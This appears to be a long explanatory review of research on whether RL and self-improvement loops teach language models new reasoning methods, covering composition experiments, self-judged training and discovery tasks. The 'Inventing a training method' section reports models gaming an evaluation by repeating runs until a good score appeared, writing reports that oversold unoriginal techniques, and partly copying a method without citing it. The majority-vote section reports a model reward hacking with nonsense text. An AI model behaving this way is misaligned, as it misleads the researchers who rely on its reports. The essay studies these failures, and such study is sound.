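In one problem, the model had to interleave "vptqj" with "nar" and then add "xbh", with its vowels removed, to the end, which gives "vnpatrqjxbh". After the first stage, the model worked on the interleaving and stopped. After RL on pairs, it did both parts. Before RL on pairs, the model ignored the combination entirely in more than half of its answers to problems with three functions. RL on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining mistakes came from applying a single function incorrectly.

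Rejection fine-tuning may have done badly because some traces reached the right answer despite ignoring a function. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, which leaves a string like "nar" unchanged, so a trace that ignores func_16 can still be correct. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to copy that trace, whereas GRPO would compare it with failed traces, where ignoring a function should be more common.

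The skill also transferred to Countdown. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the model on the basics of both tasks and then ran RL only on string functions. After RL on combining functions, the model solved about 35% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers, compared with 20% after RL on single functions and 17% without RL. It solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no training on Countdown basics failed completely.

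Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama's pretraining may already have supported this kind of composition. This objection is strong because code is full of nested functions. The first stage may even have suppressed the ability, since it trained the model on about 116,000 single-function examples. In that case, RL on pairs would have restored an existing ability and applied it to new functions. Still, the experiment shows that the model could not compose functions reliably before RL, and that RL on pairs made composition work on functions that were not in the RL problems.

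*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of three-problem chains after RL on pairs of problems joined into one, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. Because the model could already solve about 40% of the chains without training on joined problems, this is mostly evidence that practice makes chaining more reliable.

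### Known steps that did not combine

A model that can solve each step does not always learn to combine the steps through RL. *Select and Improve*, the work on forward and backward reasoning, also tested chains of short problems in which the answer to one becomes part of the next. RL on chains of three to five problems improved performance greatly when the fine-tuning data included chains of two, but not at all when the data included only separate problems, even though the model could solve the parts. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

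In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found both outcomes in a single experiment. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451. Three small models learned F and G separately to near-perfect accuracy. None of them solved any of 150 test problems that mixed two to four operations, with 64 samples per problem.

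Qu then ran the same GRPO procedure on all three models. The two Qwen models still solved nothing, while Gemma-3-1B reached 47.6% with one sample per problem. Before RL, Gemma had solved none of the test problems, but according to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. These rare successes were apparently enough for GRPO to build on.

A few examples of mixed operations could provide the successes that RL lacked. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems with one sample per problem, and RL raised this to 45.2%. With 64 samples per problem, RL raised the share solved from 18.0% to 48.2%, so it did more than make the model repeat solutions it could already produce.

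Qu proposes measuring, before RL, whether the model ever samples a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, RL should mostly amplify what it already does. If it can do only the steps, it has to learn to combine them during RL and may get no reward. If it can't do some of the steps either, it probably needs other training first.

However, a model that fails a test of a single step may still be able to use that step. Some models learned F separately but saw G only in 300 examples of mixed operations. They scored almost zero when asked to apply G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly in longer solutions, and RL raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%.

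### More reliable steps

RL can also make long problems solvable without changing the procedure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, make this argument with simple probabilities. If a problem has M steps and the errors are independent, the chance of solving it is

P(problem) = P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step M).

A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The chance that 128 attempts all fail is about 73%, so the problem would usually look impossible after that many attempts. If RL raises the accuracy on each step to 70%, the chance of success rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. Slightly more than doubling the accuracy on each step therefore makes the model about 69 times as likely to solve the problem.

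To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in four invented notations. One notation resembles the three rotors of an Enigma cipher machine. Letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model adds the letters in matching positions, wrapping around after 25, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The tests chained two to five operations.

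Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, it solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight after RL. The average success rate on these was about 60%. The product of the step accuracies also predicted the final accuracy fairly well after RL, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 across the reported cases. However, RL made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

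Wang and colleagues count a newly solvable problem as a new capability, and by that standard RL clearly added some. But a model that works through five operations in order after RL probably already used that strategy before RL and failed because it made too many mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that a model can go from no observed successes to many without a new strategy.

This may also explain why RL on single steps helped with the invented notations but not with the string functions. Llama's main problem with the string functions was ignoring some of them, and practising one function at a time couldn't fix that. With the invented notations, the main obstacle seems to have been errors in the individual operations.

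### Getting started without any successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for ways to start RL on tasks that the model never solves at first. They used DELTA, a set of programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry tapes of coloured marks. For these, the model writes a program that reads marks from the front of the tape, can add marks to the end, and decides whether to accept the robot. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining.

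In the HAS group of puzzles, a program has to accept tapes that contain a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 samples per puzzle. GRPO made no progress when the reward went only to programs that passed every test.

Training worked in two stages:

1. The researchers rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, and almost no programs passed every test.
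2. They then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were completely correct. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

The flat stretch probably included some complete solutions. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a complete solution about every 13 steps. The partial credit seems to have raised the success rate from almost zero to just high enough for ordinary RL to improve it further.

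Partial credit gives the model extra information from the researchers, and it did not always help. On a harder group of puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit only if those puzzles were closely related. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for HAS, but puzzles of similar difficulty about reading colours as numbers did not.

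Sun and colleagues conclude that the model discovered a strategy it could not execute before. The success rate is better evidence that the model could not execute the strategy before than that it discovered it. To find red followed by blue, a program can wait for red, move to a second state, accept if the next mark is blue, and stay in the second state if it is red again. As the researchers note, this is how a finite-state machine works. Such machines are a standard topic in computer science, so the general method may not have been new to the model, even though the language was.

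DELTA also tested how far the learned skills extend. The model practised writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. After RL, it solved 60 to 70% of problems in several combinations of complications it had not seen, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost no problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easy to combine because a program can join separate modules without any new reasoning steps.

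Longer training may also take a model past its base model's limits. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL by Liu, Diao and colleagues, as having made progress on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. *Select and Improve* also cites it as a sign that new abilities may emerge from continued RL on difficult problems. But Wu and colleagues found that, overall, a later ProRL model could no longer solve more problems than it had newly become able to solve.

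In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University attribute much of the disagreement to the training setup. They argue that short length limits, narrow problem sets and all-or-nothing rewards lead RL to concentrate on solutions the base model already produces. In their own work, adding rewards for progress within a trace let a model solve many hard problems that an SFT model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They also expect RL to build longer procedures when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Each extra round of trying, checking and revising then makes success more likely, so RL rewards traces with more rounds.

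### A wall in ordinary mathematics

These gains are harder to find on standard mathematics problems. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on MATH and compared which problems the models could solve before and after training. They sampled 64 answers per problem at several levels of randomness and used the best level for each model, because RL can make a model's answers less varied.

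With RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve only two new problems in the examined part of the training set and none in the test set. The paper calls this limit a coverage wall. The largest gains came on problems the model already solved about half the time.

To see what had improved, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each trace included the essential steps of the reference solution and whether it carried them out correctly. Even a model with half a billion parameters usually had a suitable plan. RL mainly improved execution, reducing basic errors in arithmetic and logic but making little difference to errors involving high-school mathematics. Comparing traces with one reference solution could miss an unusual method, though the researchers think most of these problems have only one natural approach.

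Qin, Park and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model had to infer a sequence of actions from a problem and then carry it out. The pretraining data included misleading cues that often, but not always, pointed to the right action. At first, RL only slightly expanded the set of problems the model could solve. The set grew more when the researchers removed the cues, reduced the number of possible actions or used four times as many RL problems. The limit on RL's gains on MATH may therefore depend on the training data as well as on RL itself.

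### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as new. *Select and Improve* treats longer chains of a known skill as an improvement of an existing strategy, so the results with string functions could fit its account if Llama could already nest functions. Yuan and colleagues call the same kind of change a new skill. Wang and colleagues require only that a previously unsolved problem become solvable, and Abdulsalam and colleagues look for moves that were absent from the pretraining text.

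If a strategy is a general approach to problems, a macro like bae → a is too specific to count as one. The habit of doing several contractions at once is closer to a strategy, because it applies to many strings. But none of these experiments shows a model learning a general approach through RL, such as working backwards when it had only worked forwards before.

The disagreement also has a factual part, since known steps combined in some experiments and not in others. The best predictor is whether the model sometimes succeeded during training:

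| Experiment | Known before RL | Successes early in RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting rules | single contractions, often in a row | on many level 1 problems | valid shortcuts |
| Pairs of string functions | each function | some | combinations of three or more |
| F and G, Gemma | each operation | on 6 of 2,000 problems | 47.6% accuracy |
| F and G, two Qwen models | each operation | none seen on test problems | no change |
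| Manufactoria, HAS puzzles | general programming | almost none before partial credit | all test puzzles solved |
| Forward reasoning only | the forward method | mostly lucky guesses on inversion problems | no backward reasoning |

A success helps only if the model achieved it by using the procedure that RL is supposed to build. The forward-only model earned rewards for lucky guesses, but those guesses provided no information about how to work backwards.

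How much the new procedure differs from the old one probably matters too. A macro contraction is an ordinary line with one intermediate result left out, so the model can produce one by chance within an otherwise normal trace. Backward reasoning differs from forward reasoning from the first step, so a model that has only practised forward solutions would have to produce a whole trace in an unfamiliar order before it got any benefit.

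The training problems also have to give the model a reason to change. The cap in the rewriting task ruled out the ordinary solution to harder problems, and a model failed the problems that paired string functions if it applied only one. In *Select and Improve*, by contrast, RL on problems no longer than those in fine-tuning made the single-strategy models slightly worse on longer problems. The forward-only model could have gained from learning backward reasoning, so a reason to change is not enough without useful successes.

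Short runs can miss changes that come late. Macro contractions took about 5,000 iterations to begin increasing, and the HAS puzzles needed about 450 steps after the partial credit. The runs with F and G lasted only 150 updates, so the two Qwen models might have improved eventually. But length can't explain everything, because the runs in *Select and Improve* lasted 500 to 1,000 steps and those with string functions about 600. (The amount of sampling per step varies, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.)

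The difficulty of the test problems helps explain why these results differ from those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models caught up with RL-trained ones after many attempts. Yuan and colleagues also found that the base model caught up on problems with one or two functions. With five functions, however, the RL-trained model's lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. An average over easy and hard problems could hide this growing lead. But averaging is only part of the explanation, because Qin, Park and colleagues looked at MATH problems individually and still found almost no newly solved ones.

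Composition can also be hard to recognise in natural language. RRV and colleagues found that more traces combined several of Pólya's heuristics after RL, but their model had practised each heuristic beforehand, and its pretraining data may have contained the combinations. A stronger test would be to pretrain a model from scratch only on forward reasoning and the separate steps needed to work backwards. RL could then train the model on inversion problems whose answers are too varied to guess, with a length limit that only backward solutions could meet. If the model learned to work backwards, RL would have composed the strategy from those separate steps.

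## Whether self-improvement can add new reasoning methods

In the experiments on composition, people chose the problems, wrote the checker and set the limits that made a new procedure worthwhile. In self-improvement, the model does some of this work. It attempts problems, sometimes generates them or judges its own attempts, and is trained on the results. The process then repeats with the updated model. Whether this loop can add a new reasoning method depends partly on what counts as new.

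### What counts as a new method

A model might usually solve the earlier puzzle about 120 chickens and rabbits with 328 legs by trying one number of rabbits after another. If it sets up equations in one trace out of a thousand, a self-improvement loop could make equations its normal method. Its scores might rise a lot, but it would be using a method it already had.

Suppose instead that the model has never written an equation, but can count legs, subtract and divide. It could solve the problem by combining these familiar steps in a new way. It could first assume that all 120 animals are chickens, which would have 240 legs. That is 88 legs too few, and each rabbit has two more legs than a chicken, so dividing 88 by two gives 44 rabbits.

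A solver can let x stand for the number of rabbits and do arithmetic on x before knowing its value. No sequence of operations on known numbers includes that step, so a model without it would have to acquire it as a new one.

Whether a method contains a new step or only combines old ones in a new way depends on how large a step is. If each token counts as a step, every method is a combination, because the model can already write every token. Operations that the model can carry out when asked are a more useful unit.

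To spread a rare method, a self-improvement loop mostly needs enough samples for the method to appear, a check that recognises correct answers, and some problems on which the method beats the usual one. Equations have a large advantage over trying numbers when a problem involves 12,000 animals, but little when it involves 12, because trying numbers then works well enough.

A new combination first has to turn up by chance, as the shortcuts in the rewriting puzzles did.

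More samples from the same model probably won't be enough to produce a new reasoning step. The model needs either information from elsewhere, such as a teacher's trace, a tool or the result of an experiment, or a series of problems that crude versions of the step already help solve. Checking the attempts can also keep the model from learning the step, because a model that judges its own work and has never calculated with an unknown may reject a correct solution that does so.

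### Loops in which the model marks its own work

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested self-improvement loops in which the model received a set of problems without answers and had to supply everything else itself.

The problems were Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says Bob is a knave, and Bob says they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement about Bob would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, which makes the difficulty easy to control.

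In the basic version, Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then, under a different prompt, judged each one several times. A solution counted as good or bad only if enough verdicts agreed. The researchers then trained the model with DPO, which makes the better solution in a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

They also tried three extensions. In the first, the model revised solutions it had rejected, and they trained it on the pairs in which it accepted the revision. The second repeated the basic loop three times. The third trained first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five. The other versions trained only on the smaller puzzles, and every test included puzzles with up to eight people.

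| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 75.8% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles then harder ones | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Correct labels, one round | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
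| Correct labels, easy puzzles then harder ones | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of about 8 to 13 points, which compares every self-supervised version with the 53.3% in the last row. That figure took two stages of training with correct labels. When the amount of training matches, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 points after two stages. In both cases, the model's own verdicts achieved about 62% of the gain that correct labels gave. (This is slightly generous, because the self-supervised scores are the best of several settings for how many verdicts had to agree.)

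The larger Gemma 3 12B came much closer, rising from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision, compared with 53.6% after one round with correct labels. That is a modest target, however, since the 4B model reached about the same score after two stages with correct labels. A model with 1 billion parameters hardly improved, and revision often made its correct solutions wrong. This kind of loop therefore depends on how well the model can already judge and repair its own work.

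Self-training raised accuracy with one sample but barely changed the share of puzzles solved within 32 samples. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly makes the model more confident in solutions it could already reach. The improvement on puzzles with six to eight people also fits this conclusion, because larger puzzles mostly require more of the same case-by-case checking.

The gains were also smaller outside these puzzles. After self-training on general reasoning problems, many of which had no answer a program could check, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500.

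### Rewarding agreement

A model can also supply its own reward by voting among its answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each question 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and ran RL with a reward of 1 for every trace that reached it. Voting is a rough check because a model's correct answers tend to match each other more often than its mistakes do.

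At first this worked about as well as labelled RL, which uses real answers. On two of three training sets, the best scores on new competition problems matched those of labelled RL and were roughly double the base model's. On the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, the model reached 75% of the final performance of labelled RL. After 400 to 600 steps its accuracy began to fall and then collapsed.

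By the end of training, the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximized its reward, because each of the 32 traces was rewarded for matching the majority answer, even if that answer had nothing to do with the question.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. Stopping early worked, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to tell when accuracy had peaked. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and they could identify these problems without labels by how strongly the votes agreed.

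In another remedy, the original base model voted once on every question, and RL used those fixed labels throughout. Training became stable, and the results were about as good as before. Updating the votes during training had therefore added little, whereas a real self-improvement loop should benefit from better labels as the model improves. Most of the gain seems to have come from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer that its base version would have reached by a vote.

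Voting has a particular weakness when the aim is to spread a rare method. Suppose that a model's usual method leads to the same wrong answer in 20 of 32 traces, a rare method gives the right answer in 3, and the other 9 answers all differ. Take each trace's advantage to be its reward minus the average reward of the group:

| Traces | Advantage with the correct label | Advantage with a majority vote |
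|---|---|---|
| 20 with the usual method, wrong | −0.09 | +0.38 |
| 3 with the rare method, right | +0.91 | −0.63 |
| 9 others, wrong | −0.09 | −0.63 |

An update based on the correct label strongly favours the rare method, whereas one based on a vote suppresses it on a problem where it would have been the most useful. Voting can still help a rare method if the usual one produces scattered mistakes, because three matching answers might then be the largest group. But when the usual method makes a consistent mistake, rewarding agreement trains the model to make that mistake more often.

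### Making the attempts less alike

A reliable check solves only part of the problem, because repeated attempts are often nearly the same. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, measured this repetition in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In independent attempts at short programming tasks, 77 to 78% of the failed programs gave the same failing output as an earlier attempt at the same task. On MATH-500, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer.

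The LEAF method gives the model its last attempt, the checker's result and any error messages, and prompts it for a corrected answer. It clears this memory on every fifth attempt so that one bad idea does not affect all the later attempts. With 24 checked attempts per problem, Qwen solved 80.8% of the problems using LEAF, compared with 77.4% using independent sampling. Olmo solved 84.5%, compared with 78.2%.

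LEAF matched the final result of independent sampling with about a quarter of the checker calls, although a full run took about twice as much computing time. It also depends on an outside checker, which gives the model information it did not have, even when the checker reports only that an answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues then trained each model to answer without the memory as it would have answered with it. On new problems of the same kinds, Qwen averaged 64.7% and Olmo 63.0%, beating the best competing method by 1.6 and 1.8 points. Much of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, since answers became 60% longer. The researchers had also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so the training may have partly restored a way of working that Qwen already had.

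Updating the parameters during the search did not consistently change how many problems the models solved. The models searched more widely because of the information in the prompt, and they could do so without any training.

Another way to vary the attempts is to have the model propose an idea before it tries to solve the problem. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained two models together. One reads a problem and writes an "abstraction", a short note with a useful technique, lemma or warning. The other uses the note to solve the problem.

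One of their problems asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the trained model suggested describing each divisor by its powers of 3 and 5. The set then needs at least one divisor with the full 3⁴ and at least one with the full 5². With 15 divisors in all, this gives

(2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸) / 2¹⁵ = 109/128,

because 12 of the divisors lack 3⁴, 10 lack 5², and 8 lack both.

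The proposing model's reward for a note is the solver's average success rate with that note, and another model screens out notes that contain the answer. To stop the solver from ignoring the notes, Qu and colleagues also gave it problems without notes during training and never rewarded it on those problems.

On AIME 2025, the 1.7-billion-parameter solver averaged 42.5% with the proposed notes, while the same model after ordinary RL scored 37.9% without notes. When both had the same large number of attempts, the solver with notes solved 87% of the problems and the model without notes solved 82%. Solutions written with different notes also differed from each other more than repeated solutions without notes did.

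This shows that proposing ideas first leads to a wider search. But the loop had help with its first ideas, because Qu and colleagues began by fine-tuning the proposing model on summaries of many attempts at each problem, written by o4-mini, a much stronger model. They also compared RLAD at large numbers of attempts with a model trained by ordinary RL, which often reduces variety, so part of RLAD's lead could come from avoiding that loss.

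Notes from the trained proposer, a small model, also raised o4-mini's single-attempt accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8%. The small model had learned from o4-mini how to write such notes, so they probably did not contain techniques o4-mini lacked. More likely, they brought up a known technique at the right moment.

### Discovery tasks

Most of these tests use problems with a standard solution. Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, built 27 families of tasks that are closer to scientific research. In each task, a program hides some fact, such as which part of a circuit is faulty or which rule a list of numbers follows. The model chooses experiments within a budget, reads the results and gives a final answer, which the program checks.

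Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model over several rounds, at first only on the model's own successful attempts and later also on a limited share from two stronger models. Its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8% on the twelve main task families used in training. On three families kept out of training, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, but all of that gain came from two of them. The third involves working out the hidden rules of a simple machine from its responses, and the model never succeeded at it before or after training.

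Part of the improvement was in following the required output format, not in reasoning. The largest gain was on group testing, where success rose from 32.6% to 80.4%. Before training, 59% of the attempts at this task ended because the model didn't write its actions in the required format. On the other eleven training families, the average gain was 3.4 percentage points.

In all ten families where the model had succeeded at least occasionally, its success rate rose, though often by too little to rule out chance. In the five where it had never succeeded, it gained at most one success each. Easier versions did not always help the model solve harder ones. In a task about discovering a rule, it solved three quarters of the introductory problems and none of the standard ones.

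In these tasks, a correct check could also reinforce the wrong method. In one family, the model was supposed to find the combined effect of two causes by intervening in the system, but it could sometimes guess closely enough from observations alone. After training, it answered 19 of 24 of these questions without intervening, up from 5 of 23, while its success rate in the family barely changed. The checker judged every answer correctly but did not examine how the model had reached it. Lorup recommends also checking which experiments a model ran.

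RL achieved much more on two other task families, which simulate laboratory work. In one run, success at deciding whether a claimed effect holds up in a new experiment rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. The tasks, tools and starting model all differed from the other experiment, so the two results don't show that RL is a better way to learn discovery. The starting model also already succeeded about a fifth of the time.

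### The comparison with AlphaZero

People who expect self-improvement to produce new methods often cite AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Given only the rules, it started with random moves, and within a day of training it could beat the strongest existing programs. Chess players found some of its play original, especially the way it gave up pieces for a lasting positional advantage.

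AlphaZero used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. Before each move, a search program used the network to look ahead through many continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search program's choice and the result of the game. The improved network made later searches better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

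This is evidence that a self-improvement loop can go beyond human knowledge. But the games had advantages that most language tasks lack. The rules determine who has won, so the program could not be rewarded for a false win. It also always played an opponent about as strong as itself, so it regularly won and lost, whereas a language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem.

The search space is also much larger for a language model. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves to choose from, and a Go player has a few hundred at most. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000, and a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a proof, whereas random chess moves sometimes end in checkmate.

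Language models therefore can't start from nothing the way AlphaZero did. Pretraining on human text narrows the plausible next tokens to a handful in most places, which makes useful attempts common enough to reinforce. It also keeps those attempts close to the way people write and reason. A model could in principle move far from that starting point over many updates, as long as each one improved its results.

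Absolute Zero, which Qi and colleagues compare with their own method, applies self-play to language models. The model invents small programming problems and solves them, and a program checks both the problems and the answers by running the code. This check is reliable, like the numerical test LADDER used for integrals. Absolute Zero needs no problems written by people, but unlike AlphaZero, it starts from a pretrained model.

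AlphaZero's programmers supplied its general strategy, which was to look ahead and evaluate the resulting positions, and it used this strategy from its first game to its last. It learned through training which moves and positions were good. Because it gained new knowledge but not a new strategy, we can't infer from its success whether a model that knows only trial and error could learn to work backwards.

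### Inventing a training method

The strongest models have far more knowledge to combine than the small models used in most of these experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested invention directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

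Sol's and Fable's techniques were compared with SDPO, the self-distillation method that Kim and colleagues had tested on mathematics. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Sol's technique gave 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much the technique slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied methods it had already learned. Fable's technique gave no improvement.

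Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and by writing reports that made familiar or ineffective techniques sound new. A self-improvement loop that used such reports to check its results would reward exaggeration.

Owen and Bye then tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. These models did better but still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper to read. Part of the difficulty is therefore in carrying out an idea, which makes the first two models' failure weaker evidence about their ability to think of one. The test also covers only one method, and human researchers would not reliably reinvent a particular paper's method either.

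*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also describes a lack of variety in research agents, but over a longer period. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. When they received criticism, they added caveats to their existing findings. These models can backtrack within a single mathematics problem, so a model that can use a strategy on short problems may not use it in a project that lasts for days.

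### Proofs of open problems

Evidence from mathematics, however, suggests that self-improvement can do much more than make familiar solutions more frequent. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems. No proofs of these results had been published, so the models could not have copied them from the literature. At the very least, they combined known steps in ways that nobody had published.

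The correctness of the proofs doesn't establish whether any of them contains a new step. A proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't check whether the central idea is original, comes from a neglected paper or adapts a standard tool from another field. To judge that, specialists have to extract the main ideas from each proof and compare them with earlier work. This can be difficult when a proof is very long and written for a computer, because its central idea may be spread over thousands of routine lines.

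How people used the models also matters. If a mathematician suggested the approach, rejected bad directions or split the problem into parts, the proof shows what a person and a model can do together, and the new method may have come from either. Even if the model worked alone, it may have found the idea while working on the problem, without any self-training on earlier attempts. A proof by itself doesn't show which stage of training, if any, made the idea possible.

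To trace a method to its source, researchers would need to search everything the model learned from. For a leading model, this includes the pretraining text, demonstrations by paid experts, traces from other models, and the problems and successful attempts used in RL. Companies publish very little of this. Outsiders can search the public literature, but they can't rule out that the method appeared in a private demonstration or in a trace from an earlier model.

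Access to all the data would make the search possible but not easy. The same idea can appear in different notation or in another branch of mathematics, where a text search would miss it. A model might also combine two half-explained remarks from separate documents, and then it would be unclear whether the data contained the method.

Epoch AI's test shows how much such tracing can depend on luck. Among the newer models, GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial copy of SDPO, but it didn't mention SDPO or any other source in its report. Owen and Bye recognised the method because they had chosen the SDPO paper as their standard and the record of Astra's work included a search for "SDPO". With a proof of an open problem, nobody knows in advance which source to look for. Finding one would show that the method was not new, but if the search fails, the question stays open for as long as the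 training data is private.
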